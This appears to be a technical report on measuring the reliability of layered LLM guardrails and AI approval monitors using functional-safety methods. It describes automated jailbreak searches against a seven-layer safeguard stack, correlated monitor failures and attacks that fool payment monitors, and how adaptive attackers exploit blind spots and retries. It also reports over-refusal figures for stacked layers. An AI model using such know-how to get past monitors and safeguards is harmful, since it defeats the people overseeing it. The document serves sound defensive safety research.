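An escalation should count as a catch only if a person reviews the action before it runs. If the action runs without review, the escalation gives no protection. If the system holds the action until someone answers, the escalation is a catch, but the reviewer becomes another layer with its own miss rate. Yang had no data on reviewers, so the study reports results both ways, counting escalations as catches and as misses.

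#### How far the result carries

The team that built the rule layer also supplied all three sets of actions. It had tuned the rules on one set and added more after finding gaps with another, which probably made the rules look better. So Yang repeated the test on 558 risky shell commands from another team. The rules missed 431 of them, and the misses of the rule-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

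The labels and verdicts were also noisy. For the cloud set, a person disagreed with 31 of 224 proposed labels, and the researchers dropped those cases, which made the set clearer than real traffic. Judging actions one at a time instead of in batches of ten changed roughly one verdict in ten. An older version of Opus answered 50 of 112 batches, and often only a log field recorded this. But the gap between rule-judge and judge-judge pairs appeared again when Yang collected verdicts from fixed model versions, so it does not depend on one set of verdicts.

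### A seven-layer stack under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of safeguards against software that searches for prompts the stack will miss. They used two older open models with 7 billion parameters, Vicuna and Llama 2, and 100 harmful requests, which they call behaviors. A behavior counts as breached if the attack gets a harmful answer. They repeated each search three times.

The stack consisted of seven layers:

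- a filter that measures how unusual the text looks to the model
- a statistic for unusual tokens
- two probes that read the model's internal numbers at different depths
- a guard model with 8 billion parameters
- an added system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote

#### Three meanings of "fail together"

Testers can measure joint failure in three ways, and the results can differ.

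| Quantity | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attacks each layer separately and compares which behaviors succeed |
| Shared failure on one input | Sends the same prompt to both layers |
| Residual of the assembled stack | Attacks all the layers running together |

Two layers might both be vulnerable on the same behavior but to different prompts, with each layer stopping the prompts that the other misses. Their shared vulnerability would then be high, but their shared failure on one input would be low. The formula with φ applies to shared failure on one input. An operator needs to know the residual, because that is what an attacker faces.

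#### A control without safeguards

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna's layers separately, the correlations between pairs that did not include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These values are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because the behaviors breached in repeated runs of the same attack on Vicuna without safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this control value by more than 0.03, which is within the variation in the control itself, since the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.09.

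Much of the correlation arose because some behaviors are far easier to elicit from Vicuna than others, which is the kind of variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee modeled. When the researchers controlled for how often each behavior succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

An operator can't ignore correlation caused by the behaviors, because the layers still fail together. But the cause affects the remedy. If a behavior is easy to elicit from the model, training the model to refuse it may help more than replacing one filter with another.

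#### Layers that change nothing

The researchers then scored the layers on the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and one of the probes were perfectly correlated on Vicuna because neither blocked any prompts. Four of the seven layers almost always returned the unprotected model's answer.

On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway, so the outcomes still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Crediting the probe with its block rate in a worksheet would repeat the mistake of reading recall as diagnostic coverage. A test of a stack therefore needs a run without safeguards, both to reveal layers that do nothing and to separate the layers' shared misses from the difficulty of the cases.

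#### The assembled stack did worse than predicted

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer separately and counted the behaviors that succeeded against every layer. They used this count to predict the residual, then attacked the layers together.

| Model and stack | Best single layer | Predicted residual | Measured residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vicuna, without the guard model | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
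| Llama 2, without the guard model | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Without the guard model, the attack succeeded against the stack on Vicuna for 57 percent of behaviors, instead of the predicted 47 percent. With the best single layer alone, it succeeded for 65 percent, so stacking the layers helped, but less than half as much as predicted. On Llama 2, the six layers together did no better than the best one alone. On Vicuna, none of the four pairs that the researchers assembled did better than its stronger layer.

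The prediction already allowed for overlap between the layers. Multiplying their six attack success rates on Vicuna would have given 14 percent. Each rate partly reflects Vicuna's own resistance to the attacks, so the product counts that resistance six times. Anyone combining published attack success rates has to separate the model's refusals from what each safeguard adds.

With all seven layers, the comparison is uninformative because the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Alone, it let the attack succeed on only 3 percent of behaviors, but it let a second automated attack succeed on 19 percent with about one thirtieth of the search budget. The other six layers had lower breach rates under the second attack, as expected from its smaller budget. A miss rate for the guard model would therefore be misleading without the name of the attack, even if it were not combined with another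 layer's.

#### Grader noise

When the researchers ran the automatic grader twice on identical text, 4.7 percent of its verdicts on whether a breach had occurred changed. They reduced this noise by taking the majority of five verdicts on each response. The grader also returned a refusal instead of a verdict for 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader classified 167 of those as breaches. Counting every refusal as a safe outcome would have made most safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better.

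On responses that the first grader had judged, the two graders agreed 78 to 87 percent of the time. One of the researchers labeled 618 responses, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and found 494 breaches where the automatic labels showed 402. Using the human labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 percentage points per safeguard, but still left no pair of safeguards clearly above the control. The noise in the labels is too small to explain why attacks succeeded 3 percent of the time with the guard model and 74 percent with no safeguards, but it could affect the smaller differences between the other layers.

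The results do not give a beta for a current commercial stack, because both models date from 2023 and the tests used single messages instead of long conversations or agents. The method also works only when the safeguards fail fairly often. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded so rarely without safeguards that the control correlation varied between 0.17 and 0.50, and the full seven-layer stack let none of 300 attempts through. Measuring shared failures in a stronger stack would take far more test cases.

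### Added layers also block more harmless requests

A harmful case has to get past every layer, but any single layer can block a harmless one. If the layers' false blocks are independent, the rate for the stack is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)...(1 − fₙ)

where f₁ to fₙ are the false-block rates of the layers. Seven layers that each block 1 percent of harmless requests would together block 6.8 percent. In the illustrative example by Darapaneni and colleagues, an input and an output classifier block 4.9 percent between them.

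Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a much higher rate of false refusals. Vicuna by itself refused 8 percent of 100 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and with the most restrictive single layer it refused 39 percent. When the layers were tested one at a time, it refused 60 percent of the prompts with at least one of them. With all seven layers together, it refused 83 percent, including 23 prompts that it had not refused with any single layer. The full stack also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts, chosen because models often refuse them wrongly.

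The extra 23 refusals came from interactions between layers. The system prompt and the aggregator change what the model generates, so the layers do more than classify a fixed answer. No calculation from their separate false-block rates would have predicted these refusals.

Overlap between layers lowers the combined rate of false blocks. If the seven layers had refused independently, the expected rate would have been 81 percent, compared with 39 percent with complete overlap. A layer whose mistakes differ from those of the other layers can catch more harmful cases but also block more harmless ones. An operator has to measure both effects before deciding whether to add it.

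### What should a common-cause term for a stack contain?

A guardrail checklist could follow the IEC 61508 approach, with a question about each cause of failure that two layers might share. The causes below come from the failure modes in the worksheet and from the studies above.

| Shared cause | Effect | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or faulty configuration | Several layers fail open together | Incident logs and tests that switch a service off |
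| Gap in language, length or policy | Every layer misses the same group of cases | Separate tests for each group |
| Difficult cases | Layers misjudge the same text | Joint misses on one labeled set, with a control run |
| Same model family or training data | Layers may learn the same mistake | Comparison with a layer of a different type |
| Same source of evidence | False information misleads every layer that reads it | Tests in which one source is wrong |

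These causes need separate entries because a single beta would not show which remedy works. Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of harmful cases. Of those 10 percentage points, 0.1 come from an outage that disables both judges, 1 from a category that neither covers, and 8.9 from misjudgments. If the judges share 46 percent of their misjudgments, as Haiku and Opus did, shared misjudgments add 4.1 points to the joint miss rate. Separate misjudgments that happen to coincide add another 0.2, so the joint miss rate is 0.1 + 1 + 4.1 + 0.2, or about 5.4 percent.

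Replacing one judge with a rule layer that misjudges different cases would lower this to about 1.9 percent. Most of the remaining misses would come from the missing category, so adding that category to one layer would then help more than adding another judge. Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted 1 percent from the start, without revealing the gap.

The two stack studies suggest how much credit to give different pairings. A second general-purpose LLM judge should get little credit, even if it comes from another company. A rule layer paired with a judge should get much more on cases the rules cover, but an operator should not assume full credit, because the pair did only about half as well on the other team's commands. A layer that never changes the outcome should get none, even if its mechanism looks very different.

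Giving the layers different evidence may do more to keep them from missing the same attacks than giving them different models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested 12 monitors that check an agent's payments. Each combined one of four small models with one of three sources: the invoice, the company's record of the supplier, or the supplier's portal. Each attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraudulent payment affected only monitors that read the same source, whichever model they used.

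Zanolini then compared a rule that requires approvals based on at least two sources with one that counts votes. At equal safety, the source-based rule blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 percent. Under one attack, correct payments received approvals based on only one source, so no rule using just the 12 monitors could have been both safe and reliable under every attack tested. Adding a conventional program that compares payment details solved this for the attacks in the study. The approach works for payments because independent records exist, but when a classifier judges whether text is harmful, there is often no second record to check against.

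A checklist can guide the design, but nobody has calibrated its scores for guardrails. Until someone does, an operator should base any numerical claim on the upper confidence limit for the rate at which all layers of the assembled stack miss the same case. For Yang's rules and Opus, the operator could claim a miss rate below about 2.6 percent on similar actions, although multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives 1.4 percent. Testing the stack takes as many cases as testing a single layer against the same target.

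## Why does a failure probability lose its meaning against an adaptive adversary?

The miss rate of one layer or a whole stack predicts future failures only if future harmful cases resemble the tested ones. An adaptive adversary is a person or program that changes its inputs in response to how the safeguards behave, so its inputs move away from the cases the guardrail stops.

### The assumptions behind a hardware failure rate

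An engineer who enters 60 FIT for the pressure trip assumes several things about how faults and demands arise. Most of these assumptions do not hold for a guardrail under attack.

| Assumption | Pressure trip | Guardrail facing an adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Faults arise independently of anyone's intent | Yes, apart from sabotage | Mostly |
| The rate is stable over the useful life | Roughly | No: it jumps when someone finds a gap |
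| Past units predict future ones | Yes, for similar parts and conditions | Only for attacks that people already use |
| Demands do not seek out the fault | Yes | No: attackers search for it |
| Failures do not spread from unit to unit | Yes, apart from common causes | No: knowledge of a gap spreads |

Most gaps in a guardrail are unintentional and come from thin training data or a badly written policy. But ISO/IEC also describe model poisoning, in which an attacker inserts malicious data during training. Attackers may also cause outages on purpose. An outage rate measured when nobody was trying to overload the guardrail does not predict how often it would go down if someone did. This matters most for a guardrail that fails open.

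A guardrail's miss rate can rise overnight, without wear or any change to its model or threshold, if someone posts a way past it. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) describes a similar difference between safety and security engineers. Safety engineers expect the argument for a certified system to stay valid until the system or its use changes substantially, while security engineers have to revise theirs faster, for instance when someone discovers a new vulnerability.

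A component database is useful because next year's resistors fail much as last year's did, but a guardrail's record covers only the attacks people have tried so far. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defenses against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its rules) and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Each defense was tested in isolation and with ample computing power, so these results don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a commercial stack. They do show that the original rates would have been badly wrong as failure probabilities in a safety worksheet.

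Overpressure occurs when a pump malfunctions or a person makes a mistake, whether or not the trip is working, so the fraction of time the trip is out of action equals its probability of failure on demand. This equality does not hold against attackers. In his slides *Security and Software Engineering*, Bellovin warns, "Your adversary is creating improbabilities." One of his examples is the race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in an unlucky order. It may almost never appear in ordinary use, but an attacker can arrange the order.

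Zhao discusses software faults that each appear about once in 5,000 years of ordinary use. Removing 100 of them prevents only 0.02 failures a year, so a developer who cares about reliability can reasonably leave them alone. But an attacker who knows how to trigger one of them can do so every minute.

A valve that sticks in one refinery has no effect on a valve in another. A guardrail's fault is in every copy from the start, and people can tell each other about it. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) uses the term "class break" for a vulnerability that opens every system of one kind. A burglar who picks mechanical locks needs skill and time for each door, but someone who finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks may be able to make a card that opens all of them, and can then publish software that lets unskilled people do the same.

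Schneier compares the two situations to insurance risks. Burglaries and house fires hit scattered houses, while a flood hits the whole neighborhood or nobody. Both kinds of risk can affect the same number of houses on average. If 1,000 services each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach this year, about 10 will have one, and almost never more than 20. If they all use the same guardrail, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds a gap in it and uses it against all of them, the average is still 10, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

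Schneier points out that attackers, unlike floods, adapt to defenses. Buying guardrails from different developers may not be enough to avoid a class break, because inputs crafted to fool one model often fool models with a different architecture, according to ISO/IEC.

### Chance misses and blind spots

How much harm a 1 percent miss rate allows depends on what happens after the first miss. Suppose that a guardrail misses every harmful request with a probability of 0.01, whatever its wording, and that each try is independent. The chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is

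1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951

The calculation for failure-free demands also applies to an attacker. A tester needs 299 failure-free cases to support a PFD below 0.01, and an attacker who makes 299 tries against a guardrail exactly at that limit has a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Lowering the miss rate to 0.001 raises the number of tries to about 3,000, which a program sending ten requests a second would complete in five minutes.

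If a guardrail misses at random, one success doesn't make the attacker's next try more likely to work. Each try still has only a 1 percent chance, so 1,000 people who each want one harmful answer need about 100,000 tries between them.

Suppose that the guardrail always stops 99 of every 100 kinds of request and always misses the remaining kind. Someone who picks kinds at random needs about 100 tries, on average, to find the one it misses. After that, every request of that kind succeeds. If the finder tells 999 other people, the whole group needs about 1,100 tries for everyone to succeed once, instead of 100,000.

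An ordinary test gives a miss rate of 1 percent in both situations. To tell them apart, a tester has to resend the requests that got through. If the misses are due to chance, about one in 100 will get through again, and if there is a blind spot, all of them will. Classifiers with fixed settings are much closer to the second result because they normally classify the same text the same way.

After attackers discover a gap in the guardrail, the miss rate depends on the share of harmful requests that use it. If that share is k, and the guardrail misses 1 percent of the other harmful requests, the overall miss rate is k + 0.01 × (1 − k).

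| Share of harmful requests using the gap | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 9.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 100% |

The guardrail's software is the same in every row. The miss rate reaches 10 percent, the upper limit for SIL 1, once about one harmful request in 11 uses the gap.

The operator can lower the miss rate again by closing the gap, so repair time matters. Suppose one gap becomes public each year, half of all harmful requests then use it, and the operator needs ten days to close it. The average miss rate for the year is about 2.4 percent, and nearly 60 percent of the misses occur in those ten days. If news of the gap also attracts new users, that share is higher. Known faults in the pressure trip hardly affected its PFD because someone repaired them within a shift.

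### Average and worst-case coverage

The PFD formula, Σ P(x) × F(x), weights the guardrail's failure on each input x by how often that input occurs in the operational profile. An attacker who chooses the inputs also chooses P(x), and can put all the weight on the input where the guardrail is most likely to fail. The PFD then becomes

PFD (worst case) = max F(x), for x in R

R is the set of reachable inputs, which are those that the attacker has the skill, time and access to find and send, and that would still produce the harmful result. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, F(x) is either 0 or 1, so one reachable miss makes the worst-case PFD 1, however many other inputs the classifier stops.

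Many attackers have less control than this and may know only that a certain kind of request tends to work, without knowing an exact text that always does. Service A in the earlier example had an average coverage of 90.9 percent, but only 40 percent for requests in a rare language. Its coverage is 40 percent against attackers who know about that weakness, and zero against someone who has found a text that always passes.

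This changes which improvements are worthwhile. Raising coverage of short English requests from 98 to 99.9 percent increases service A's average by about 1.5 percentage points, and so does raising coverage of the rare language from 40 to 70 percent. But only the second improvement hinders attackers who choose which language to use.

Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense's robustness should be measured by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. That standard is right for finding out whether a gap exists, but poor for comparing guardrails that all have gaps. An attacker may find one guardrail's gap in an hour and need months to find another's, yet both have a worst-case PFD of 1. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how hard each defense was to break, but an operator also needs to know this because R grows with the effort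 an attacker can put in.

### Does probability apply to deliberate attacks?

Some security engineers reject probabilities altogether because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that reliability engineers had made the same mistake twenty years earlier, when they thought that software failures could not have probabilities because they were systematic. But "systematic" describes only how a fault causes a failure, not when the next failure will occur.

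Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to the word "deliberate". The attacker knows what he wants to do, though he is uncertain about the system. The owner does not know who will attack, how or when, even if the owner knows the system well. Intrusions are therefore unpredictable to the owner, and probability is the proper way to describe that uncertainty. For a one-off event, the probability has to be a degree of belief, because there is no series of similar events to count.

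They do accept that intent matters. Once intruders have found a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so later intrusions follow a different pattern from the first. One measure they suggest is therefore the average time to the first successful intrusion. In the blind-spot example, this would be the time needed for about 100 tries, and it would remain meaningful after the 1 percent miss rate had lost its meaning.

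This argument shows that an owner can reason with probabilities about attackers, but not that the share of misses in a test set is the right probability to use. Littlewood and Strigini say that their approach cannot precisely predict how many attacks will go undetected. It is better suited to comparing designs or laying out an expert's assumptions for others to criticize.

#### When a second layer helps against an attacker

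Littlewood and Strigini argue that whether redundancy improves security depends on the attack, in response to the common objection that anyone who can defeat one defense can defeat two copies of it. Their example is a service that runs on several servers, any one of which can keep it running. If each server has its own well-chosen password, an attacker who has to guess them all needs several times the effort. If all the servers share a software defect, the extra effort is minimal. And if corrupting one server is enough to subvert the rest, adding servers gives the attacker more places to start. Similarly, running two copies of the same guardrail classifier protects against an outage of one copy, but not against attacks the classifier misses, because both copies miss them.

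Besides adding copies, designers can isolate layers from shared causes of failure, which Littlewood and Strigini call separation. They can also build the layers by different methods, which is forced diversity, or choose each layer for its strength against the attacks most likely to get past the others, which is tailored diversity. Most of the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed relied on separation or forced diversity, and none tailored its layers to particular threats.

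Tailoring requires miss rates for each category of attack. Let P(Cᵢ) be the share of attacks in category i, and let QA|i and QB|i be the shares of that category that layers A and B miss. Both layers can't miss more of a category than the better layer misses alone, so

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(Cᵢ) × min(QA|i, QB|i)

This bound does not require the layers to fail independently. The following figures are illustrative.

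| Category | A misses | B misses | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests in English | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Requests in a rare language | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| Mix of 90% English, 10% rare language | 7.8% | 9.5% | 2.3% |

If all the attackers switch to the rare language, A's miss rate rises from 7.8 to 60 percent. The pair's miss rate stays at or below 5 percent for any mix of these two categories, so an operator could state that limit without knowing the mix. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix, and therefore recommend measuring detectors by category instead of on an average mixture.

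The 5 percent limit no longer holds when attackers can choose individual texts within a category. An attacker who finds a text that both layers miss in the rare language can send it every time. Tailored layers make such texts fewer and harder to find, but they do not make the failure rate fixed.

### How IEC 61508 handles malevolent action

Functional safety engineers also have to consider attackers, but outside the failure-rate calculation. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses of the edition in force. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1 requires analysts to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including malevolent or unauthorized action. If such an action is a foreseeable security threat, they should carry out a separate security threats analysis. If that analysis identifies threats, they should carry out a vulnerability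 analysis and specify security requirements under clause 7.5.2.2. The standard refers to the IEC 62443 series for guidance on both.

None of these clauses gives a failure rate for attacks or a target probability for stopping them. The chapter criticizes the standard for not requiring any specific action to improve cybersecurity. IEC 61511, the version for process plants, goes further by requiring a design with the necessary resilience and a security risk assessment that covers the likelihood and possible consequences of attacks. These clauses don't set a numerical scale for resilience either.

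The separation is not perfect even for hardware. According to the chapter, an intruder can create a hazard, make a known hazard more frequent or disable the safety function. With overpressure once in ten years and a PFD of 0.00026 for the pressure trip, a rupture would occur about once in 38,000 years. If an intruder did nothing but cause overpressure every day, a rupture would follow within a day of any undetected dangerous fault. Such faults appear at a rate of 60 FIT, or about once in 1,900 years, so ruptures would be more frequent than the one in 20,000 years that the owner could tolerate.

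The intruder has made ruptures about 20 times as frequent but cannot raise the rate further by causing more overpressure, because the trip must first develop a fault. This physical limit holds however clever the intruder is. A guardrail does not limit an attacker in this way, because its blind spots are already there to be found.

The third edition keeps the division, but the IEC's 2025 draft adds that measures are essential throughout the relevant life-cycle phases if an assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable cybersecurity risk. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, an October 2022 mailing-list post by someone involved in the revision, predicted that many people would be unhappy because the committee draft had "essentially completely" left cybersecurity out.

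Other documents make the same separation. *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, a framework for coordinating safety and security, has separate clauses on threat-risk assessment and malevolent actions. The OPC Foundation states that its specification for safety communication contains no measures against attacks. The Foundation calls for a threat and risk analysis of the final application under IEC 62443, and says the specification can be applied meaningfully only if the risk from attacks is adequately reduced.

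A hardware failure rate holds only if separate security measures keep attackers away from the device. A plant owner can help meet this condition with locked cabinets and isolated networks. The operator of a public chatbot can protect the guardrail's settings and logs in the same way, but not its input, because the service has to accept text from anyone, including attackers.

Johnson and colleagues warn that a motivated adversary can make the real risk much higher than the safety estimate, and so undermine the whole safety argument. They propose that safety and security teams keep their own methods but exchange information at agreed points. For a guardrail, one such point would be the discovery of a new gap. The security team would report it to whoever maintains the worksheet, who would withdraw the affected miss rates until the developers had closed the gap and retested the guardrail.

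### Four replies in defense of rates

#### Most misuse comes from unskilled people

Most people who misuse a chatbot probably have no special skill and make similar requests from month to month. Littlewood and Strigini support part of this view. They place attacks on a range from vandalism by large crowds, where analysts can collect plenty of data, to one-off attacks by hostile governments, which are nearly impossible to forecast statistically. They compare forecasting crowd behavior to forecasting elections or what people will buy.

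The reply holds where there is no adversary, as when a person in crisis asks about self-harm or an agent misunderstands its instructions. It also holds for casual misuse, as long as the operator keeps measuring and the mix remains stable. But as Schneier points out, unskilled people can copy what a skilled person has published, so a mix that was stable last year may change next week.

The reply also fails when a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests come from casual users, and the guardrail misses 1 percent of these. The remaining request comes from a skilled attacker and always gets through. The overall miss rate is then 1.1 percent instead of 1 percent, a difference an operator could easily overlook. If the skilled attacker's request does 1,000 times as much harm as a casual user's request that gets through, that attacker accounts for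 99 percent of the expected harm. So a measured miss rate could be accurate and still reflect almost none of the risk. Zhao likewise treats reliability claims as an addition to separate safety and security arguments, not a replacement for them.

#### Randomized and hidden safeguards

Randomization can make an attack that exploits a blind spot succeed only by chance. If a service has ten guardrails with different weaknesses and picks one at random for each request, a text known to get past only one of them succeeds on 10 percent of tries instead of every time. An attacker who can keep trying still has a 95 percent chance of success within 29 tries. If the operator suspends an account after three blocked requests, the chance of success per account is 27 percent.

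Randomization helps most when retries are limited, and attackers with many accounts weaken that limit. The operator could instead assign one guardrail to each account for a longer period. Retrying the same text from the same account would then be useless, but the text would work on the first try from one account in ten.

The 10 percent figure is valid only if no text that attackers can find gets past more than one of the ten guardrails. A text that gets past all ten succeeds whichever one the service picks. ISO/IEC report that neither random changes to the input nor a combination of different models is always sufficient against attacks. They advise testing random input changes against attacks that account for the randomness.

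Hiding a guardrail's design may delay an attacker, but the operator can't calculate a miss rate from that delay. Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that designers of codes have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows everything about the system except the key. They can calculate the chance of guessing a random key because they know how many keys are possible, and they can replace the key quickly. A hidden guardrail has no comparable number of possibilities, and each refusal gives the attacker some information about it.

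#### Hardware standards already treat design faults without a rate

A blind spot in a guardrail classifier is a systematic failure, and IEC 61508 controls systematic failures through development methods instead of numerical targets. The standard sets no target rate for systematic failures in ordinary software either, so its lack of a rate for semantic misses under attack is not an objection specific to guardrails.

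This reply successfully defends the standard, but it includes the admission that the rate is missing. The methods are also weak against attackers, because the faults left after testing and early use tend to be rare, and rarity offers no protection once an attacker knows about them.

Process requirements for a guardrail would also have to include security methods. Johnson and colleagues explain that security standards group requirements into classes, each meant to protect against a group of vulnerabilities, so that engineers can respond more effectively when someone discovers a new vulnerability. A similar requirement for guardrails could oblige developers who learn of one text that gets past the guardrail to look for related texts and block the whole group within a fixed time. That would shorten the period in which the miss rate is near 100 percent, but would not provide a way to predict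 how often such periods occur.

#### A bounded threat model can be verified

The last reply is that operators can state what an attacker is able to do and prove a guarantee within those limits. Bensalem and colleagues apply their contracts, each with a stated assumption and guarantee, to three layers around an LLM agent. The layers check the user's instructions and policies, the surroundings and the agent's physical movements. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

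P(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃)

If each layer's guarantee holds with probability 0.99, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 0.97, even if the layers' failures are correlated. But these probabilities apply to a population of cases that satisfy the assumptions. An attacker can satisfy the assumptions and still choose cases where a guarantee fails. Bensalem and colleagues focus on safety and mention security only briefly.

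A guarantee must hold for every case within its limits to withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs. This is possible when the check concerns an action with a few well-defined parameters. For example, a payment gate can reject every transfer that exceeds $100 or goes to a recipient not on an approved list, whatever text persuaded the agent to propose it. A tester can verify those two rules completely. An attacker could still split a large payment into many small ones, so the operator would also need a limit on the daily total.

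For open-ended text, the limits tend to exclude most of what attackers can do. In the attempted proof for toxic statements, most new prompts fell outside the region, even though nobody had written them to avoid it. A guarantee for that region would not have protected against an attacker who used any of those prompts.

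## What can be claimed when the adversary adapts?

An operator who cannot state a stable miss rate for a guardrail can still measure how much work it takes to bypass it and how quickly the weakness is fixed afterward. Both measurements account for attackers who search for weaknesses, and the operator can combine them in a safety argument to estimate risk.

### Effort to breach

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, just as reliability engineers measure time to failure. Time alone is a poor measure for deliberate attacks because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and an attacker may study a copy for months before touching the real system. A bribe takes no time, but its chance of success depends on its size. Effort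 would therefore combine the attacker's time, money, skill and experience.

If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the probability that the system withstands an effort of e is

R(e) = P(E > e)

and the hazard rate, meaning the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort when none has happened so far, is

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

where f is the probability density of E. In the simplest case the hazard rate is a constant λ, and R(e) = exp(−λe). With a mean effort of 500 hours, an attacker then has a 9.5 percent chance of success in the first 50 hours, and the same chance in the next 50 if the first 50 fail.

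Littlewood and colleagues were unsure whether the hazard rate would be constant. Attackers try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the rate as they go on, but they also learn from failed attempts, which raises it. These effects might cancel. R(e) may also never fall to zero, in which case some systems would withstand unlimited effort.

If we assume that every attacker succeeds at the same constant rate, only total effort matters, so a thousand people who try for an hour each are as dangerous as one person who tries for a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues called this approach very naive, but anyone who adds up a red team's hours relies on it.

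To estimate the distribution, the researchers have to record the effort of people who gave up as well as the successful attacks. They should count only the first breach through each weakness, because later ones take little effort and come in clusters. They also need to know about breaches that the system's owner never noticed, which is possible in an experiment but rarely possible once the system is in service. To convert the result into breaches per year, they would also have to know how much effort attackers spend in a year.

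Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments in which "tame" attackers try to break into an instrumented system and then describe what they did in interviews. They advised starting with systems of modest security, which people breach often enough to study. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) briefly describes a pilot that followed, and *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward. The reward determines how much effort an attacker will spend. Even a failed attack can have value, since someone who has ruled out half of all possible passwords can sell that knowledge.

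### Security levels that describe the attacker

The 1993 proposal was partly a complaint about the "Orange Book", the US Defense Department's criteria for rating computer security. Its levels reflected the safeguards developers had built in, so a higher level did not show that a system would suffer fewer breaches.

IEC 62443, the standard for securing industrial control systems, defines its four security levels by the type of attacker. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial control systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and high motivation. None of the levels specifies a failure probability, as SILs do, so security level 3 is not equivalent to SIL 3.

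These levels resemble ranges on Littlewood and colleagues' effort scale, but they have no units. A guardrail developer could similarly claim protection against people who copy published jailbreaks, or against specialists who work for weeks. This claim would be easier to defend than a miss rate because it doesn't assume which inputs the attacker will send. It would still go out of date once a specialist published a working technique.

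### What Anthropic's red teams found

Anthropic has published the fullest record of effort spent attacking LLM guardrails. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what to allow and block. The first system, from January 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that 405 invited red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most questions in a field. The system added 23 percent to computing costs.

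The defense did worse in a public challenge on a related system, where participants had to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four obtained answers to all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

The 50-hour figure leaves out everyone who failed, so it is not the mean effort to breach. If the other 335 people had spent ten hours each (an invented figure), the group would have spent 3,550 hours in total, or almost 900 for each of the four successes.

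The successful jailbreaks also made the model less useful. Across the eight questions, its answers scored about 69 percent as high for detail as an unguarded model's. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded ones. Anthropic acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so more effort might have produced better answers.

Anthropic used this evidence to support its ASL-3 safeguards, which it applies to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set no numerical target, reasoning that nobody can base an estimate of the risk of such misuse on real-world statistics. Instead, it undertook to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

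#### The 2026 successor

In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, the first-stage probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage. The second stage's final score weights the probe at 0.55 and a separate exchange classifier at 0.45. The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the combination did better than either part.

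One study compared four systems by offering bounties to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused | Computing cost, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
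| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

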